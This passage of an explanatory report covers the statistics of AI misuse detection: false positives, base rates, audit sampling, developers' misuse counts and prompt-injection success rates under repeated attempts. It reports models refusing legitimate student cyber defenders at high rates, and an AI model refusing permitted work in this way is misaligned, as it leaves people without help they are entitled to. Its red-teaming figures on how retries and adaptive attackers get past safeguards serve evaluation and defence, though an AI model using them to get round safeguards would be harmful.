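However, the 1% has to come from a test on exchanges that the first filter flagged. The harmless exchanges in that group are the ones that most resemble attacks, so the second stage is likely to make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. If it wrongly confirmed 20% of them, 1,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 8.6%. Multiplying two false positive rates measured separately on ordinary traffic can therefore greatly overstate precision.

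Google DeepMind uses a variant of this design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the model's internal state while it processes a prompt. The model computes that state anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model. Prompts with a low probe score pass, those with a high score trigger an alarm, and only those in between go to a language model for classification. In the configuration with the lowest error, about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. The combination had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped.

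This arrangement saves money where the probe is confident, but it doesn't filter out false alarms with very high probe scores, because those never reach the second judge.

### What the benchmarks and the Gemini study measured

BELLS is an independent benchmark of filters and other systems that supervise language models. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presents its 2025 edition, which compared five specialised products with six general models simply asked to label prompts as harmful or benign. GPT-4 ranked first, detecting about 87% of harmful prompts, whether direct or disguised, and wrongly flagging 1.5% of harmless ones. The benchmark used more than 4,000 harmful prompts, but the false positive rates are based on only 330 harmless ones.

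The BELLS score gives half its weight to detection, divided equally between direct and disguised prompts, and half to avoiding false positives. This is a reasonable way to prevent a system from winning by flagging everything, but it suits settings where attacks are common. Grok 2 scored higher than DeepSeek V3 (0.896 against 0.839) because it detected considerably more, but it also had a higher false positive rate (7.2% against 0.7%). On the invented service, Grok would raise about 720,000 false alarms a day, compared with 70,000 for DeepSeek, and would catch fewer than 20 additional attacks. The margins of error on both false positive rates are large, so the tenfold gap is uncertain.

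Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) dropped the combined score in the successor benchmark, *BELLS-O*. They tested 33 systems and reported detection, false positives, delay and cost separately because, they argue, the right balance depends on the deployment. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the best detector of harmful requests, caught 94.9% of them and flagged none of the harmless ones.

That 0.0% comes from the benchmark's 300 harmless prompts; it also has 1,100 harmful ones. Wrongly flagging one harmless prompt would make the rate 0.33%, more than six times that of the invented detector, so the set is too small to show whether a system is good enough when attacks are rare. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline requests, which real users do send, and they acknowledge that the benchmark does not cover real deployment traffic.

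Their jailbreak test, by contrast, would greatly overstate the number of false alarms on a normal service. It counts a harmless request as harmless even when it is written as a jailbreak, and few ordinary users write such prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts in that test, which shows that it reacts to the form of a request more than to its content.

Kramár and colleagues came closer to real conditions in their Gemini study. They tested for cyber misuse and measured false positives on about 33,000 short, harmless coding prompts, some from real user traffic. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of these prompts. It missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Attacks still made up more than a third of the test prompts, so the study, like BELLS, did not use a realistic base rate.

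A test set doesn't need a realistic share of attacks, because an operator can calculate precision afterwards, as Abbasi and colleagues did. With the probe's error rates, the hypothetical service would get 91 true alarms and 70,000 false ones a day, a precision of 0.13%. This is probably a poor forecast for Gemini, where the threshold and traffic may differ, but it suggests why a probe works better as a first stage than as the only basis for punishing a user.

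#### Weights in place of a base rate

Kramár and colleagues allowed for rarity in another way. When they chose the probe's threshold, they gave false positives on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. To see what that implies, write out the average cost of errors:

cost per exchange = b × (1 − D) × cost of a miss + (1 − b) × F × cost of a false alarm

The tenfold weight on false positives therefore combines the rarity of attacks with the relative cost of the two errors. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it treats a missed attack as about 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm. At 1 in 1,000, the factor is about 100. Either ratio could be sensible, but an operator who copies the weights without knowing the base rate can't tell which ratio they are using.

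In an earlier version, Kramár and colleagues weighted missed attacks at 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the same probe design flagged only 0.21% of ordinary prompts but missed 16.7% of direct attacks, nearly twice as many as with a weight of 5.

### What a false alarm costs

A precision of 2% can be acceptable if a missed attack could be disastrous and a false alarm is a minor nuisance. Mariaccia and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings, a missed attack outweighs an occasional false alarm. But whether false alarms are only occasional depends on the base rate. With GPT-4's results, the invented service would have roughly 1,700 false alarms for each true one.

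Whether that is too many depends on what the operator does about an alarm. Responding is worthwhile when

precision × benefit of stopping an attack > (1 − precision) × cost of a false alarm

which means that precision has to exceed

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + benefit of stopping an attack)

The table applies this to four responses, assuming that stopping an attack is worth £10,000. All the sums of money are invented.

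| Response to an alarm | Cost of one false alarm | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Second automated check | £0.01 | 0.0001% |
| Refusal | £1 | 0.01% |
| Account ban | £500 | 4.8% |
| Report to the police | £20,000 | 67% |

The first filter's precision of 1.9% is ample for a second check or a refusal but too low for a ban. At the 65% precision reached after the second stage, a ban would be justified and a police report would not, though only narrowly. Different figures would change these thresholds, but the order of the four responses would probably stay the same. A user who is wrongly refused can usually rephrase the question, and at the first filter's false positive rate this happens once in 2,000 harmless exchanges. A ban can cut somebody off from their work. If every false alarm led to a ban on a different account, the service would wrongly ban 1.8 million accounts a year. A police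 report could expose an innocent person to an investigation, and 5,000 false reports a day would also make the 99 real ones hard to find.

The table leaves out the time needed for human review. At five minutes per alarm, 5,099 alarms a day would take 425 hours to review, enough work for 53 full-time reviewers who would each find about two real attacks per shift. Axelsson's worry about operators applies to human review, though not to automatic refusal, because people who see almost nothing but false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones.

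The benefit of stopping an attack is at least as uncertain as the harm from a false alarm. *The Safety Penalty*, an opinion piece from the security vendor Cisco Talos, argues that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. If that model is equally capable, a refusal prevents little harm, so the operator needs higher precision to justify it. A refusal prevents far more harm if only the most capable models can give the help the attacker wants.

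Operators can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It analyses what it calls waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. A simple version for an AI service would be to ban an account only after several alarms. False alarms don't occur at random, so a second alarm on the same account is weaker evidence than it would be if they did. With random false alarms, it would multiply the odds by D / F again, which would make it very strong evidence.

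### Who gets the false alarms

The Gemini probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as requests to explain a past breach. If a programmer and a security specialist each send twenty such prompts a day, and the errors are independent, a rule that bans accounts after two alarms in one day would have about a 0.9% chance of banning the programmer on any given day and a 39% chance of banning the specialist.

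Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI studied such users directly in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291 of the requests (12.2%). Every request came from a legitimate defender, so this refusal rate is also a false positive rate for that group.

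The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better or worse. The count is broad because Campbell and colleagues searched the responses for typical phrases and included vague, generic advice along with outright refusals.

The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs. They were therefore most likely to refuse defenders on tasks that require discussing attacks.

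The refusal rate also varied with wording, from 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" to 11.2% for the rest. But the published rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained such words, so nearly nine in ten refusals had some other cause. Campbell and colleagues found the same thing using classifiers to predict refusals. One that used only the keywords and statements of authorisation did hardly better than chance (0.572, where 0.5 is chance), while one that used the overall meaning of the request reached 0.827.

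Requests that told the model the work was authorised were refused more often than those that didn't, 21.8% against 11.6%. People might mention authorisation mainly when a request sounds alarming, which would explain the gap even if the statement itself had no effect. To check, Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests without the claim, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the statement caused some of the refusals, perhaps because attackers so often make the same claim. The study also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack-related word and a statement of authorisation, but this figure deserves less weight because the other percentages imply that it rests on only about ten requests.

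An average over all traffic can hide a high false positive rate for a group like this. Suppose defenders send one in every thousand exchanges on the invented service, or 10,000 a day, and the safeguard wrongly flags 12.2% of those. Defenders would then account for 1,220 of the 5,000 daily false alarms, nearly a quarter, while the false positive rate for the whole service stayed at 0.05%.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true positives. For an AI service, that would mean sorting false alarms by type of request and calculating precision for each type. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) partly does this by proposing to judge a request in part by its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely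 to make it. If thousands of defenders ask a question for every attacker who does, the base rate of attacks is very low, so most of the people blocked by even a fairly accurate filter will be defenders.

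## Estimating how many attacks there are

An operator can count the exchanges its safeguard flagged, but a missed attack looks like any other exchange in the logs. The operator therefore has to estimate the base rate of attacks, which it needs to calculate precision and to forecast how many attacks will succeed.

Developers more often publish a count of what they stopped, such as "we blocked 10,000 attacks". In the invented example below, a filter blocked 10,000 requests in March, 1,000 of which were harmless. The other rows show four possible reasons the count rose to 19,000 in April.

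| | Attackers | Attempts each | Detection rate | False alarms | "Attacks blocked" | Attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 500 | 40 | 45% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| April, more attackers | 1,000 | 40 | 45% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 22,000 |
| April, more retries | 500 | 80 | 45% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 22,000 |
| April, better filter | 500 | 40 | 90% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 2,000 |
| April, more false alarms | 500 | 40 | 45% | 10,000 | 19,000 | 11,000 |

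In each April scenario, the company could announce that it had blocked nearly twice as many attacks, whether the number of missed attempts had doubled, stayed the same or fallen by more than four-fifths.

Real counts have the same problem. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for child abuse material. In the second half, it reported 5,005. Anthropic described matching uploads against known material for both periods, but it mentioned detection classifiers only for the second. Better detection therefore probably explains some of the eightfold rise, but the counts don't show how much.

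### Reading a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to have people read exchanges picked at random, whether or not the safeguard flagged them. If a share b of exchanges are attacks, the chance that n random exchanges include none is (1 − b)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − b) ≈ 3 / b

If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 exchanges to be likely to find one. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours of work. Finding one attack in 300,000 exchanges would still be compatible with a base rate anywhere from about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, reviewers would need to find around 100 attacks, which means reading 10 million exchanges, a full day's traffic on the invented service from the previous section.

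#### Sampling more where scores are high

Most detectors give each exchange a score, and reviewers can read more of the exchanges with high scores. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a similar system for online content. Each day, the system draws a random sample in which risky or widely seen content is more likely to be selected, then adjusts for those unequal chances to keep the estimate unbiased.

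Suppose the invented service has 100 attacks among its 10 million daily exchanges, and 90 of them are among the 100,000 exchanges with the highest scores. About one exchange in 1,100 in that group is an attack, so reading 3,300 at random gives a 95% chance of seeing one. That is a ninetieth of the number reviewers would have to read if they sampled from all exchanges. To estimate the total, reviewers read 10,000 exchanges from each group, scale the number of attacks they find up to the group's full size, and add the results.

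| | Exchanges | Attacks | Reviewed | Each attack found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 10 |
| All others | 9,900,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 990 |

On average, the reviewers find nine attacks in the high-score group, which count as 90. They nearly always find none in the low-score group, so the estimate for the whole service is usually about 90. In roughly one audit in a hundred, they find a low-scoring attack, which raises the estimate to about 1,080. The estimate is unbiased because it averages 100 over many audits, but a single audit's estimate will probably be too low and may occasionally be far too high.

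Even if reviewers find no attacks in a sample of 10,000 low-scoring exchanges, there could still be up to about 3,000 a day among all low-scoring exchanges, at 95% confidence. Weighted sampling is very good at counting the kinds of attack the detector recognises, but much less useful for other kinds. An audit should report the two groups separately, because a single total would hide how little the reviewers know about the second.

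#### Whether a reviewer can recognise an attack

The calculations so far assume that reviewers label every exchange correctly. The system in the 2026 paper uses a language model to label exchanges and checks the model against a set of trusted labels. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, most of the exchanges the model marked as attacks would probably be false alarms, so people would have to reread every marked exchange.

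Even a careful person may not be able to tell from one exchange whether it is an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of threat activity, such as translating a text or modifying code, could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Some attackers also deliberately spread out their work. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), one group in Yemen divided its missile programming among many conversations so that no single prompt would reveal the whole plan. Sampling accounts and reading each one's history makes more sense for cases like these, though it takes longer and gives a base rate per account instead of per exchange.

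Reviewers also can't read traffic the operator doesn't keep. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that gave researchers access to Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and used a channel with no data retention to hide the content. If attackers prefer such channels, an audit of the retained traffic will underestimate the base rate of attacks.

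### Subtracting the false alarms

An operator who knows the detection rate D and the false positive rate F can try to estimate the base rate b from the share of traffic the detector flags, using the same correction as for a judge's mistakes:

b = (flag rate − F) / (D − F)

Suppose the detector flags 0.05% of traffic, or 5,000 exchanges a day, and catches 99% of attacks. In tests, its false positive rate was between 0.04% and 0.05%. At 0.05%, false alarms would account for every flag and the estimated base rate would be zero. At 0.04%, the estimate would be about 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 attacks a day. The operator therefore cannot tell whether there are any attacks, even though the false positive rate is uncertain by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

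More testing helps little. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.001 percentage points would take about 17 million harmless exchanges, and someone would have to check that none of them were attacks. The estimated base rate would still be uncertain by about 1 in 100,000 either way, which is as large as the true rate on the invented service.

It is far cheaper to read a sample of the alarms. If reviewers read 500 of the 5,000 and find that ten are real, precision is about 2% and there are about 100 true alarms a day. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50 to 180. Dividing by the detection rate then allows for the attacks that the detector missed:

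attacks = alarms × precision / D

With a detection rate of 99%, this gives 101 attacks a day. But the detection rate comes from tests on known attacks, and real attackers may use methods the testers didn't think of. If the detector catches only half of real attacks, there are 200 a day, and if it catches a tenth, there are 1,000. The number of true alarms is solid evidence of the minimum number of attacks, but the accuracy of the estimated total depends on the accuracy of the detection rate.

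### Comparing what two detectors find

Two detectors running on the same traffic can give an estimate of the number of attacks without a test set. Ecologists use this method to count animals, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose detector A finds 60 attacks, detector B finds 50, and 30 of these are found by both.

| | Found by B | Missed by B | Total |
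|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Missed by A | 20 | ? | ? |
| Total | 50 | ? | ? |

B found 30 of A's 60 attacks, which is half. If B is equally good at finding the attacks that A missed, it finds half of all attacks, and since it found 50, there must be about 100:

total = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The detectors found 80 different attacks between them, so about 20 escaped both. The 95% range for the total is roughly 84 to 116, allowing only for chance.

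The range assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently, and they often don't. Suppose there were another 100 attacks in a language that neither detector handles. The true total would be 200, but the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100. Two filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same attacks, so their overlap will usually give too low a total.

The formula can also overestimate the number of attacks. If one detector specialises in fraud and the other in malware, few attacks will appear on both lists. With an overlap of only ten, the formula would give 300 attacks even if there were 100. False alarms also raise the estimate because the detectors usually make different mistakes. If each list also contained 20 false alarms missing from the other, the estimate would rise from 100 to 187.

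Reviewers should therefore confirm every alarm before comparing the lists, and estimate each kind of attack separately. Pairing detectors that use different evidence, such as a prompt filter and a monitor for groups of linked accounts, also helps. Some attacks are still hard for any detector to find, so reviewers should treat the result as a probable minimum.

### Prevalence and the proactive rate at Meta

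Social media companies have faced this problem for years. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes two measures that are easy to confuse.

Prevalence is the estimated percentage of content views that were of rule-breaking content. Meta estimates it by having people label a random sample of views, drawn more heavily from places where violations are more likely. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. In Meta's example, a prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% for nudity means 18 to 20 such views in every 10,000, where the range is a 95% confidence interval. When a violation is too rare for the sample to measure, Meta gives only an upper limit. Its example for terrorist propaganda is 0.04%, which is forty times the base rate of attacks on the hypothetical AI service. An AI developer using the same method would often get only an upper limit too.

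Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the proactive rate as the percentage of the content Meta acted on that it found and dealt with before any user reported it. The rate therefore excludes posts that Meta misses and nobody reports. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts that break the rules. It finds 970 itself, removes another 30 after complaints and misses 9,000. Its proactive rate is 97%, but its detection rate is 9.7%.

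That distinction became a public dispute in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents. According to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform*, the documents raised concerns about whether the company's metrics fully showed how it handled abuse. Facebook (2021) answered that its proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". It pointed instead to prevalence, which had fallen by almost half. The concession was correct, so the 97% should not be read as the share of hate speech that Facebook caught.

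Outside reviews didn't remove the ambiguity, because a proactive rate can be calculated correctly without measuring how much content was missed. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an advisory group that judged both measures reasonable. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) records that the accounting firm EY found the figures for the last quarter of 2021 fairly stated according to the specified criteria.

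A falling proactive rate is just as hard to interpret, because a company that relies more on user reports will have a lower rate even if users see as much harmful content as before. Meta made this change for less severe violations in January 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* says that prevalence stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas. Social Media Today concluded from a 20% drop in proactive detection of bullying that users were seeing more of it, which may be true but doesn't follow from the drop alone.

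#### What an AI developer would have to change

Prevalence counts only the content that got past Meta's enforcement. The equivalent for an AI service is the share of exchanges in which an attack succeeded. If the invented service stops 99 of its 100 daily attacks, its base rate of attempted attacks is 1 in 100,000, but its prevalence is 1 in 10 million. To get attack volume from prevalence, the developer would have to add back the attempts it blocked.

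Meta also assumes that harm is proportional to views. That assumption is reasonable for nudity or insults but poor for AI misuse, where one answer about a biological weapon could do more harm than a million rude jokes. An AI developer would need a separate figure for each kind of harm.

The figures also exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Nearly all chatbot traffic is private, so the same exclusion would leave little to sample.

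Finally, changing the labeller can change the result. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says that Meta will use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. Unless Meta labels some of the same samples by both the old and new methods, readers won't know whether a change in prevalence comes from a change in what users see or from the new labeller.

### Counts, rates and denominators in developers' reports

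OpenAI and Anthropic publish many counts and a few rates, but rarely the total traffic or number of users needed to turn a count into a base rate. The longest series of counts is Anthropic's figures for banned accounts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
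| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, which could reflect more abuse, more users, stricter enforcement or more mistakes. Mistakes may be part of the reason, because the share of appeals that succeeded tripled while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed (3.6% and 3.5%). The count may also include more kinds of bans than before. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic described bans for breaking its usage policy, and from the next report onwards it also listed its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The Chinese writer ASI 启示录 notes in *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* that Anthropic hasn't published a full breakdown of the reasons for the bans.

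A count of banned accounts doesn't measure the number of attackers either, because it can include the same operator many times. unwire.hk reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used 5,380 fake accounts to pass nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. After Anthropic banned a reseller that served biology researchers, its operator returned within days under new identities, according to Hindustan Times.

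These cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and they aren't typical misuse, so counting them can't give a rate. The units also vary. The largest case involved distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another, and Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If distillation counted as an attack, that one company could dominate the base rate for the whole service, while a biology case with a few thousand messages would hardly affect it.

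*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports a rate with its denominator. The researchers studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. But the sample included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

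The share could have risen even without an increase in dangerous users. Suppose the first half contained 400 accounts, 134 of them medium risk or higher. If better filters then deterred 161 of the 266 low-risk users before they did enough to be worth investigating, the same 134 accounts would make up 56% of the remaining 239. Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but a sample chosen for its detail can't establish that by itself.

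OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, again without a total for users or traffic. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, OpenAI filed 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces a year later. Reports rose 79-fold but pieces of content only 23-fold, so the choice of unit greatly affects the apparent growth. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or the same item, so neither figure is the number of offenders.

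OpenAI's reports on covert operations count networks or clusters of accounts. From February 2024 to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts were involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, but OpenAI rated the Russian operation at the second-highest level on a scale of impact. The rating is useful for judging harm per success, but not for estimating how common such operations are.

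Google also publishes statistics on its reports to NCMEC but, according to Briefly, doesn't specify what percentage are related to AI. Readers therefore can't use those figures to count cases of AI misuse, let alone calculate a base rate.

Few published percentages have a company's whole business as their denominator, and the closest to a share of all activity comes from Anthropic's preparations to go public. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, citing the newspaper Vedomosti's account of the company's filing, puts revenue from users who broke Anthropic's access rules at 5% to 7% of the total for January to September 2026. Those users resold access or connected from unsupported countries, which need not involve an attack, and a share of revenue isn't a share of exchanges, so it would be a mistake to use 5% as the base rate in a precision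 calculation.

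## Accounting for repeated attempts and deployment scale

A blocked attacker can usually try again, so a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts may stop far fewer than 99% of attackers. How many it stops depends on how often they retry and on whether a later attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and earlier failures don't change the chance of the next one. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

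chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each of K independent attempts has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is close to K × p when K × p is small, so ten attempts at 0.1% give about a 1% chance. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3 / p attempts, or 300 at 1% per attempt, just as it does when looking for an attack in a random sample of exchanges.

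### Three results from the same attempts

If N attackers make K attempts each, three different quantities follow from p:

- expected successes = N × K × p
- chance that anyone succeeds at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × K)
- share of attackers who succeed = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The table shows 1,000 attempts against an invented safeguard that blocks 99% of them. Attackers here carry on after a success.

| Who makes the attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Share of attackers who succeed |
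|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attackers, 1 attempt each | 10 | 99.996% | 1% |
| 100 attackers, 10 attempts each | 10 | 99.996% | 9.6% |
| 10 attackers, 100 attempts each | 10 | 99.996% | 63% |

The expected number of successful attacks is the right figure for harms like fraud, where each success does a similar amount of damage. If a single success could be catastrophic, the chance of at least one success matters more. The share of attackers who succeed shows whether the safeguard would stop most of them.

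The chance of at least one success becomes uninformative when there are very many attempts. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. Participants broke all 13 models at least once, so recording only whether each model was broken would have shown no difference between them, even though the number of successful attacks differed sharply from model to model.

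The chance of at least one success also depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent, but the expected number of successes does not. If the 1,000 attempts all use one method, and there is a 1% chance that the method always works and a 99% chance that it never does, the expected number of successes is still ten, but the chance of at least one is only 1%. When attackers share a working method, attempts on a real service become somewhat more like this case.

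### A 90% block rate when every attacker succeeds

In a hypothetical month, 100 attackers each have a 10% chance of getting past a safeguard on each attempt, and they keep trying until they succeed. Each needs ten attempts on average, so the log contains about 1,000 attempts, of which about 900 failed. The operator can correctly report a 90% block rate even though every attacker eventually succeeded.

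The block rate would be the same if the attackers were less patient.

| Attackers give up after | Attempts in the log | Successful attackers | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 failures | 410 | 41 | 90% |
| 20 failures | 878 | 88 | 90% |
| Never | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

Each attempt has a 10% chance of success no matter who makes it, so about a tenth of attempts succeed however many there are. An operator who wants to know how many attackers succeed therefore has to group the attempts by attacker. In the red team's test of 100 goals, stopping at the first success lowered the rate per attempt only because some goals were easier than others.

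A better safeguard slows down attackers who never give up, but it doesn't stop them. With a 99% block rate, all 100 attackers would still succeed, after an average of about 100 attempts each. Limits on retries help more. If the operator bans an account after three blocked attempts, the chance of success per account is 27% at a 90% block rate and 3% at 99%. An attacker who can open new accounts would need an average of about four at a 90% block rate and 34 at 99%, so the value of the ban depends on how hard it is to open another account.

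Some attacks can be repeated with no extra effort from the attacker. As Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a single prompt injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. K is then the number of agents that read the page. If 10,000 agents read an injection that works 0.2% of the time, it hijacks about 20 of them.

### Claude's results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

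Real tests seldom follow the formula, because the chance of success varies between goals. Evaluators can measure the effect of retries directly by reporting ASR at K, the share of goals reached at least once within K attempts.

Gray Swan measured how often attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded over repeated attempts, using its Agent Red Teaming benchmark for agents that use software tools. The attacks came from a public contest, and Gray Swan picked those that had worked on several models. The attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%. VentureBeat's comparison table lists the 4.7% under coding, but in Anthropic's system card the test with 1, 10 and 100 attempts covers tool use. A separate coding test gave much lower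 rates.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the formula would give

- after 10 attempts: 1 − 0.953^10 = 38%
- after 100 attempts: 1 − 0.953^100 = 99%

The prediction is slightly too high for ten attempts and much too high for 100. Differences in difficulty between goals would explain this. If 63% of goals had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the other 37% were impossible, the average success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly the measured curve. Attackers would achieve nearly all of the possible goals within 100 attempts, so further attempts would add very little.

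However, a more pessimistic mixture fits about as well. Suppose 61% of goals have a 7.7% chance of success per attempt and the other 39% have a chance of one in 2,000. The success rate is again about 5%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, but it would rise to 76% after 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% after 10,000. Three points aren't enough to tell whether the remaining goals are impossible or only difficult, so extending such a curve far beyond the largest number of attempts tested is unreliable.

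#### Attackers who learn between attempts

The formula could also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed with each attempt. Anthropic tested this with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts its prompt injections. Shade had up to 200 attempts to refine an attack. "Extended thinking" is a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts.

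| Test | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 attempts by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Coding, Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.5, standard | 0.71% | 28.6% | 76% |
| The same with added safeguards | 0.32% | 14.3% | 47% |
| Computer use, Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 14.2% | 85.7% | 100% |
| The same with added safeguards | 9.1% | 92.9% | 100% |

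Even with an adaptive attacker, every measured rate is below the formula's. Differences between scenarios apparently mattered more than anything Shade learned.

The last two rows show why a rate for single attempts is not enough. Added safeguards cut Sonnet 4.5's rate by about a third after one attempt, but provided no visible protection after 200. The apparent rise from 85.7% to 92.9% is probably noise. All the results for 200 attempts at computer use are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 scenarios and that the two rates differ by only one scenario.

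Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had an attack success rate of 0% on the computer use test even after 200 attempts, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that the next model, Opus 4.6, had a rate of 17.8% after one attempt in that setting. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The new model may have been more vulnerable, the attacks may have been stronger, or both.

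#### Newer Claude models

Later figures use a different benchmark and fewer attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

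At 15 attempts, the formula is close to the measured rates. It gives 3.0% for Opus 5 and 7.2% for Opus 4.8, and rounding in the single-attempt rates could explain some of the difference. The 63% rate for Opus 4.5 and the 2% rate for Opus 5 can't be used to measure how much Claude's vulnerability fell, because the first allows 100 attempts and the second 15, and the attacks were different.

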